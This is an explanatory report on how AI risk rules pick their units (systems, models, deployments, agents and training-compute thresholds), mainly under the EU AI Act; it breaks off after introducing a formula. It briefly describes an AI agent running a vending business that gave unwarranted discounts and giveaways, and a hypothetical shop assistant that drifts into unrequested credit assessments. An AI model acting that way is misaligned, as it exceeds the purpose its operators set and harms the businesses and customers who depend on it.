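# Units of analysis for AI risk: systems, models, capabilities, deployments, decisions and agent runs

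## What a unit of analysis does

In work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a unit of analysis is what a rule, test or statistic treats as one item. A law may apply to each AI system a company sells. A laboratory may test each model it trains, and a researcher may count each incident that reaches the press. Other units include a single decision about a person, a task that an AI agent carries out from start to finish, and the company that develops the technology.

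Nobody designed these units to fit together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI regulation as a collection of instruments from different times with different objects, including an EU product-safety regulation, an Indian data-protection statute and a changing set of US state statutes. Its running example is a chest X-ray product from Bengaluru that classifies images, retrieves the patient's record, drafts a referral and, in one hospital setting, books the follow-up appointment. The book's chapter on regulation argues that these regimes deal with the model and its data, and that a governance programme should be judged by whether it covers the stages those regimes leave out.

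### Scope, testing and counting

A unit of analysis can serve three purposes. It can supply a rule's trigger, the condition that brings a company, model, system or use under the rule. It can determine what an assessor examines, which matters because a model and the product built around it may share a brand name but give different results. It can also be the denominator in a rate of harm, and the choice of denominator can change comparisons. In road safety, for example, deaths per vehicle and deaths per kilometre driven can rank the same countries differently.

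One regime may use different units for different jobs. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, uses the model as the unit for deciding when its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act uses other units for testing. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must examine what the model can do, what it tends to do (hallucinate, for instance) and its affordances, roughly the tools and access open to it.

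When harm occurs, the unit changes again, to the incident. Providers of these models must report serious incidents, which Article 3 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead to a death, serious damage to property or one of several other listed harms. A model provider therefore has duties about events in products that other companies may have built and now run, and what it can report depends partly on what those companies tell it. A count of incidents also doesn't show how much each system is used. Ten incidents from an assistant that holds 10,000 conversations a year and ten from one that holds ten million look the same in a register, although the rates differ a thousandfold.

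### The basic terms in one product

An online shop's customer-service assistant illustrates the difference between a model and a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviews definitions from academic papers, laws and technical standards, proposes that a present-day model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. The shop probably rents its model from a large AI company. The paper defines an AI system as one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. The shop's system therefore includes the chat window, the standing instructions to the model and the database of return policies. Lawyers and engineers still dispute exactly where a model ends and a system begins.

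A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that improves a system's arithmetic. The shop's scaffold lets the model search past orders, call a refund function and try again when a lookup fails.

With tools like these the assistant can become an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions with little human involvement between steps. For example, when a customer reports a broken lamp, the assistant retrieves the order, checks the policy, pays the refund and books a courier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition. The AI Act does not define agents, but *AI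 Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act covers them as AI systems. It also concludes that when an agent is built on another firm's model, the system and the model are regulated separately, and a different company may be responsible for each.

A deployment is a model or system in use under particular conditions of access, tools, users and safeguards. This includes use inside the developer's own company. If two shops use the same model, and one caps automatic refunds at €50 while the other sets no cap, the two deployments have very different possible losses. These conditions also affect test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a 750-task evaluation by Yin and colleagues of agents that act in physical settings, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the underlying model did. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus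 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluators to record the system version, environment, task and success criteria with any score.

Capability is what a model or system can do when someone pushes it to do its best, while propensity is what it tends to do without that push. The assistant may be able to quote the returns policy perfectly and still tend to invent rules for cases the policy doesn't cover. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a tendency of this kind ultracrepidarianism and includes it among 28 propensities placed on a scale from −3 to +3. Each test item has a lower and an upper limit, and a subject should pass when its level of the trait lies between them. Skill has no such upper limit, because extra ability does not normally make an easy question harder. Caution has both limits, because an assistant with too much of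 it refuses valid refunds and one with too little pays false claims. Romero and colleagues argue that capability alone cannot predict behaviour, especially that of agents, so a law that tests only for capability leaves part of the risk unexamined.

### Expected harm and the choice of denominator

The European Commission's text defines risk by two things taken together, how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in nearly the same way. Neither definition settles what the probability is a probability *per*: per decision, per system, per year. A fuller formula makes this explicit:

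expected harm = exposure × probability of harm per exposure × severity, summed over the kinds of harm

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. Suppose the assistant makes ten million refund decisions a year, and one decision in a million exposes a customer's bank details to a stranger. The expected number of exposed customers is 10,000,000 × 0.000001, or ten a year. The risk to any one customer is tiny, but if failures are independent, the chance that the system exposes at least one customer in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. If twenty shops of this size run the same model and the fault lies in the model, the expected number of exposed customers for that model is 200 a year.

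How much each kind of failure adds to the sum depends on its severity as well as its frequency. Say each leak costs €50,000, and the assistant also pays a wrong refund of €20 once in every thousand decisions. The wrong refunds are a thousand times as common as the leaks, yet they cost €200,000 a year and the leaks cost €500,000. An auditor who tested only 10,000 decisions would get this backwards, because they should find about ten wrong refunds and would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing even one leak. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million decisions without a leak.

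The leaks may not be independent, because copies of one system share their faults. Suppose they come instead from a bad software update that happens once a century on average and exposes 1,000 customers at once. The expected number is still ten a year, but the chance of any leak in a given year falls to about 1%. A regulator who must prepare for many leaks at once would want to know which case applies, but the expected harm per decision is the same in both.

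### Schuett's requirements for legal definitions

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws on EU and US law to derive six requirements for the definitions that set a law's scope. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the EU principle of proportionality forbids regulating more than the law's aim requires, and it must not be under-inclusive, because the law would then fail to achieve that aim. It must be precise and understandable to satisfy the EU principle of legal certainty and the US vagueness doctrine. Good legislative practice also requires it to be practicable, meaning that an official can decide a case with little effort from the information usually at hand, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

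The term "AI" meets these requirements poorly. Most definitions include game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some exclude dangerous machines. If AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians is not AI. Many define AI in terms of human intelligence, which is itself in dispute. In response to the objection that courts handle vague words all the time, Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is very vague, and that judges who had to define it would face the same six requirements.

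The alternative is to start from the risk that a law should reduce and to name its main causes. Schuett sorts these into technical approaches (how developers make a system, for example by reinforcement learning, which trains it through rewards), applications (what people use it for, such as facial recognition) and capabilities (what it can do, such as physically moving objects). The paper rates each as a basis for scope:

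| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett recommends combining elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples). Combining them targets the rule at a particular risk, making it more precise and less over-inclusive. Every column fails on under-inclusiveness, and combining elements does not fix this because each added condition excludes more cases. In a revised version of the paper, Schuett finds much the same structure in the European Commission's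 2021 proposal for the AI Act, where the term "AI" had no real content of its own and the substance was in annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses. The adopted Act's definition of an AI system names no particular technique.

The ratings for capability look generous today. They suit yes-or-no examples, such as whether a machine can move objects or a virtual assistant can buy products. But hacking skill comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much counts as having the capability. A shop's virtual assistant can buy products only if the shop connects it to a payment tool, so that capability depends as much on the deployment as on the model.

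### Five tests for a unit

Schuett's requirements concern the wording of laws. A unit that must also serve for testing and counting needs to pass five somewhat broader tests.

A unit of analysis should include the harmful cases and exclude the harmless ones, which combines Schuett's first two requirements. No existing unit does this perfectly. For example, the European Commission accepts that some models below the AI Act's compute threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding.

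A unit of analysis should also be measurable before harm occurs. Using harm itself as the trigger would include exactly the right cases, but too late to prevent the harm. Heim and Koessler note that risk estimates and capability tests follow danger more closely than training compute does, but are much harder to obtain, and that nobody knows the number of users before release. They propose using an early, easily obtained measure to select the models that deserve scrutiny, and more exact tests to decide the safeguards. What an outsider can measure also depends on the unit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists different obstacles for each target of governance. Checking a claim about computing power may require proof of where a chip is, while studying a deployment requires access to its users' logs.

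A unit of analysis is flexible if it stays valid as technology changes. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), for example, observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU adopted the AI Act before agents came into wide use, and argue that a framework for conventional AI systems can be ill-suited to agents. Sun and colleagues advise legislators to define systems by what they do rather than how they do it, and to put the details into standards that can change without a new statute.

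Schuett's list omits resistance to gaming, which Heim and Koessler include in theirs. A unit is hard to game when a developer can escape it only by giving up what makes the product dangerous. A company that trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model, while one that rewrites its instructions for use gives up much less.

The last test is whether the unit identifies someone able to act. Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that illustrate this. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that the material had been drawn out by components of the system, which the developers could change. In Italy in 2023, the data-protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return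 once OpenAI had added disclosures for users. OpenAI was the right company to address because it both developed the model and operated the service. But the remedy applied to the service, and the personal data may have remained in the model.

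## AI systems and their intended purpose

The AI Act's main unit is the AI system, and the Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for. Its duties fall on providers, who place a system or model on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system under their own authority. To determine its duties, a provider first checks whether its product is an AI system. It then states the product's intended purpose, compares that purpose with two annexes to the Act, and looks for an exemption. If the purpose matches an annex and no exemption applies, the system is high-risk, and its provider must meet requirements on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others.

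### The seven elements of the definition

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each one, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Element | What meets it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers and biological systems that compute | Hardly anything in practice |
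| Some autonomy | A program that produces an output nobody specified exactly, even if a person supplies every input | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| Possible adaptiveness | Systems that go on learning in use | Nothing, because the word "may" makes this element optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that a developer encodes, and goals that an observer can deduce only from behaviour or training data | No exclusions given |
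| Inference | Machine learning, and reasoning from encoded knowledge, as in early medical expert systems | Software that only follows rules written by people, and some simple statistical programs |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions | No exclusions given |
| Influence on an environment | Effects on physical objects, such as a robot arm, or on data and other software | Purely passive systems |

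A system does not need to have all seven elements throughout its life. Some may be present only while developers build it, and others only while people use it.

Whether a program counts as an AI system depends mostly on whether it infers. The Commission excludes four kinds of program, even though some of them infer in a narrow way. The first is programs that speed up established calculations, such as a learned shortcut for cloud physics inside a conventional weather model. The second is basic data processing, such as database queries and sales dashboards. The third is classical heuristics, which are hand-written problem-solving rules. The fourth is simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

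On this reading, a chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules is not an AI system, while one that learned from past games is. Schuett's complaint that definitions of AI include harmless game-playing programs still applies to the second program, but the mistake has little effect. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because almost all the duties depend on later steps.

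Leaving out a harmful product is a worse mistake, because software that falls outside the definition also escapes every later step. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a program does only basic data processing, and it lists linear and logistic regression among the established methods. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades to score loan applicants. A bank might therefore argue that its scorecard is not AI, even though a wrong refusal harms the applicant just as much whatever technique produced it.

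### Where a system ends

The definition helps a company decide whether it has an AI system, but is little help in deciding how many it has. According to the appliedAI Institute, companies often have to decide where one system ends and another begins. If they draw the boundary too broadly, they apply high-risk requirements to more components than necessary.

The boundary between a system and the model inside it is also a problem. Sun and colleagues looked for it in existing definitions, screening 896 academic papers, of which they kept 37, and reading more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models and related terms, and many of the model definitions described a model only by its relation to a system. The AI Act similarly defines general-purpose AI models but not AI models as such.

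Most official definitions derive from a few sources, chiefly a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Sun and colleagues show that the meaning of "model" changed as these definitions developed. In the OECD's 2022 wording, a model represented the system's surroundings, as a cleaning robot's map represents a room. By 2024 it meant a core component that makes inferences from inputs. Today's language models fit the later wording, but it is hard to say what they represent.

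The paper's own definitions limit the model to its trained parameters and architecture, which settles many practical questions. Rewriting the assistant's standing instructions changes only the online shop's system, while further training the model on old customer conversations changes the model as well. The distinction matters because the Act gives model providers and system providers different duties.

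Courts and regulators have already had to deal with this boundary, as in the AlienChat and Italian ChatGPT cases, and in a third case that Sun and colleagues discuss, the company itself relied on it. Clearview AI, a US company, trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images, and regulators argued that it violated people's privacy. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral model because it was separate from the database of embeddings (strings of numbers that describe faces). The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the outcomes don't show that Clearview's argument succeeded. The case shows how a company can use a technical boundary to separate a product from the part that attracts complaints. Clearview can identify a stranger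 only by using the algorithm and the database together, so the system is the better unit for analyzing that harm.

### Intended purpose

Once a product counts as an AI system, its class depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

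A system's intended purpose differs from the objectives in the definition of an AI system. The European Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose may be to help one department with certain tasks. The purpose can therefore include conditions that the objective lacks, such as a limit on the subjects that staff may ask about. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose, but the provider of a high-risk system must still consider it when managing risk.

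A declared purpose has a practical advantage over most measures of risk because it exists before the first sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it. The disadvantage is that classification by purpose does not account for how widely a system is used. An exam-grading system used by one school falls into the same class as one that grades every pupil in a country, though the second has far more chances to cause harm.

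### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) covers AI systems in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data. If its intended purpose makes it a medical device, it can become high-risk under this article.

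In 2026 EU legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance do not normally qualify.

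The Act's new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps one test that does not depend on the provider's intention. A system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that adjusts a machine's energy use would normally not be a safety component, but it would be one if a fault in it could make the machine catch fire.

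Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, whether or not the system is part of a regulated product. The uses fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk under this route. In the European Commission's examples, a system that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list, but one that assesses only companies' accounts is not. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering, as the law requires, acts on its own behalf and not for the police. Its system is therefore not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading, although the effect on the people it flags might be much the same. The Commission reviews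 the list every year and can add uses, subject to conditions in the Act, but a harmful use that is not listed stays outside this route until it is added.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms. The delay came after work on technical standards and on national arrangements for assessing products ran late. The definition of an AI system and the first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and most of the rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI have applied since 2 August 2026.

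### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk. The system must fit at least one of four descriptions, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft:

- **A narrow procedural task.** A system may sort school applications by the grade that each child is applying for. It may not score the applications or label documents as more or less useful.
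- **An improvement to finished human work.** A system may flag contradictions in a completed decision, but it may not produce a substantially different one.
- **A check for patterns in past decisions.** A system may look for anomalies in a teacher's grading, provided that a person properly reviews what it finds before anyone changes a grade.
- **A preparatory task.** A system may find the legal provisions relevant to a claim for benefits, but it may not recommend how to decide the claim.

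The provider assesses its own system, although authorities can check the result. The four descriptions replace any further assessment of whether the system is dangerous, on the theory that a system that fits one of them does not materially influence a decision.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions. The tool might otherwise count as a check for patterns, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

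Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class because, in the Commission's view, human involvement cannot alter the purpose for which a provider offers the system. Human review can help to show that the system's task is merely procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring someone to approve each output. This closes a loophole, since an approval requirement is easy to write and a hurried reviewer may approve nearly everything. It also puts a system that only recommends refusing a loan in the same class as an agent that refuses it, if both have the same listed purpose.

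### When the purpose changes

Suppose a software company sells a shop an AI assistant for customer service only, and the shop then uses it to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. By changing the assistant's purpose, the shop has made the system high-risk, and Article 25 gives the shop the duties of a provider. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

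Since the 2026 amendment, the software company in this example would have to give the shop technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Any company that sells a flexible product has a reason to specify this, and the shop could then take on a provider's duties with little knowledge of how the product works.

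### Systems sold for almost anything

A declared purpose is easiest to apply to a product with one use. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot can draft a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, and their providers may describe them as useful for nearly everything. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the intended purpose of such a system by deciding how to use it. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider.

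Under the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its purpose then includes those uses. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

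Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as a clarification. They write that before the draft, it was unclear whether a provider could avoid high-risk status through its own description of an agent, or whether authorities could look at how people actually used it. The draft makes the unit harder to manipulate, because a provider cannot advertise a use to customers while disclaiming it to regulators. But a company can still avoid high-risk status if it doesn't advertise the use and disclaims it consistently, even if its product remains just as capable of that use.

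*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a position paper from the software trade association BSA, argues that the Commission's draft turns a test of purpose into a test of capability. On BSA's reading, a provider would have to prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, which no provider of a general-purpose system can do. This overstates the demand, because the passage concerns how a provider describes and limits its product in documents and doesn't require the provider to make other uses technically impossible. But BSA is right that feasibility depends on what a system can do, so a test that was supposed to concern intention now also depends on capability.

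The dispute may affect the final text. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and BSA was still asking for changes in September. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance guide, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has promised to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted them yet, and they will not be binding when it does.

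### Agents and purposes declared in advance

The European Commission says the Act needs no separate category for agents because the existing definitions are sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which has its own rules under the Act, and it usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission also points to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design whatever its class. But it calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

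Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion by testing agents against each element of Article 3(1). The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval before every action and one that never asks. Adaptiveness covers memory and adjustment to feedback, and influence on environments covers tool use such as sending emails and changing databases. Agents therefore meet the definition easily, but their risk class depends on their field of use, so agents with nearly identical designs can end up in different classes. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

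The European Commission's draft guidelines would also treat several agents as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual and together serve a high-risk purpose. If a lender uses one agent to collect an applicant's bank statements, another to extract the figures and a third to recommend a decision, the first two do not qualify for the exemption, though they might if they stood alone. Without such a rule, a provider could divide a high-risk system into pieces that each looked harmless.

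BSA objects that the rule could make the developer of a harmless component responsible for what a later company builds with it, whereas Article 25 places responsibility on the company that changes the purpose. The draft can be read this way because one paragraph suggests that the component itself becomes high-risk. Another paragraph classifies the combined system instead, which would not make the component's original developer responsible. The draft does exempt parts that are "genuinely separable", but BSA considers that phrase unworkable. It would be especially hard to apply to an agent that can call hundreds of outside tools.

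These rules still assume that an agent's stated purpose describes what it will do. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject this assumption. An agent works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Because the agent generates its own path, they argue, its developer cannot foresee the intermediate steps, and the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" is a basic flaw. They also object to the phrase "levels of autonomy", because they think the loop makes an agent different in kind from a model that answers once.

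Osmond and Jego claim more than their argument shows. Elsewhere in the paper, they insist that an agent's instructions, tools and permissions strictly limit its behaviour. If so, a developer can know a good deal in advance about what an agent could do, even without knowing which steps it will take. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar cannot issue a refund. Their criticism of "levels" also has little bearing on risk classes, since the Act does not assign those by degree of autonomy. A fairer objection would be that the class does not take the loop into account at all.

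Osmond and Jego also argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a company takes an openly available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. This is a real difficulty, but the Act resolves more of it than they acknowledge. It regulates the agent separately from the model, so the company that builds the agent can be the provider of a new AI system.

Gardhouse and colleagues make the more limited criticism that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have distinct roles. Agents make all of these assumptions harder to maintain, and their flexibility makes the context of use hard to specify in advance.

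An accurate statement of a system's purpose can leave out how the system is likely to fail. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who pressed for them and proposed to deliver products in person. A later version performed much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. "Running a vending machine" accurately described the purpose of both versions. That description placed the agent outside Annex III, which seems right given the small losses, but it didn't show how the agent would fail or why the later version would do worse at the *Journal* than at Anthropic.

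Assessors also test a system against its stated purpose, and agents make this harder too. High-risk systems must be accurate, but measuring accuracy requires some idea of a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is clearly correct. An assessor can tell from the agent's purpose that it deserves scrutiny, but not what a good result would be.

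The purpose can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. For example, the shop might instruct its assistant to reduce losses on unpaid orders and allow it to offer payment by instalments. The assistant might then begin to estimate which customers are likely to pay, although neither the provider nor the shop asked for credit assessments. If the provider had marketed the assistant for every kind of business decision, it would probably be high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft. If the provider had consistently excluded credit decisions, an authority could argue that the shop changed the purpose by telling the assistant to reduce losses. But the shop could reply that it intended no such use, and it is unclear how Article 25 applies to a change that arises from the agent's own choice of method.

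Nannini and colleagues advise companies that build general-purpose agent platforms either to exclude sensitive fields such as employment and credit, both in contracts and by technical means, or to design for the strictest class they can foresee. Technical limits protect better against the shop's problem, because a contract binds the shop but does not stop the agent from estimating who will pay. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways its provider cannot trace.

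The paper therefore recommends that a provider first list everything its agent can do to the outside world, along with its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list describes an agent better than its intended purpose does, and a provider can write it before release. However, it cannot specify each action in advance. For example, "sends email to customers" covers both a message confirming a courier's visit and one that contains another customer's bank details.

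## Models sorted by training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. Lawmakers use it to identify the most advanced models, regardless of how anyone later uses them. A rule based on purpose instead depends on what a provider says about its product.

### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives the training compute in FLOP:

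training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) explain the six in the formula in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Predicting one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter. Training also involves working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which is small when passages are short.

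A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only the second exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The two models are trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all the difference in compute comes from their size.

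The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this method and a second one based on hardware. The second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average fraction of that speed achieved. Either estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold without knowing it.

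### The EU's two thresholds

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The criterion is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can qualify if it handles many tasks well. For example, *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, classes the model as general-purpose although its training took only 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

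The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

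A provider should estimate the compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, for instance by forecasting benchmark scores well below those of the leading models. It can't base this argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks. The duties continue while the Commission decides. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

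### When a modified model becomes a new one

A model remains the same model no matter how much more its own provider trains it. If another company modifies it, that company normally becomes the provider of a new model only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

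The Commission expects few modifications to reach these limits at present, but much smaller ones can change how a model behaves. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters built on openly available Qwen models. An early step used 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a sixty-fifth of the lowest limit, to change the values of Qwen3.5-397B. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, while its score under adversarial testing fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. The one-third rule is therefore a poor test for a change in propensity, though it may be a reasonable one for a change in capability.

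### Designation below the line

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
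- its reach in the EU market, presumed high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

Autonomy, tools and users matter a great deal for agents, and none of them affects training compute. But tools usually belong to the system around a model, so the Commission would have to decide which products to consider.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, but it is less clear that ESM3 counts as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only do a narrow set of tasks, which could rule out a model that is dangerous in biology but not good at much else.

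The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, after the Digital Omnibus had taken effect, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force.

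### The former US line

The United States briefly had a higher threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither language model in the worked examples would have reached the general threshold, but ESM3 would have passed the biological one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*.

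California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of the bill. The May version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024, so that the law would still apply to more efficient models. The final version dropped this clause and excluded models that cost $100 million or less to train, so that the law would not come to cover cheap models as computing prices fell. Some later state laws add a test of the developer's revenue.

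### The case for compute

Compute is a useful proxy because more of it tends to produce a more capable model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a widely used formula for the relationship:

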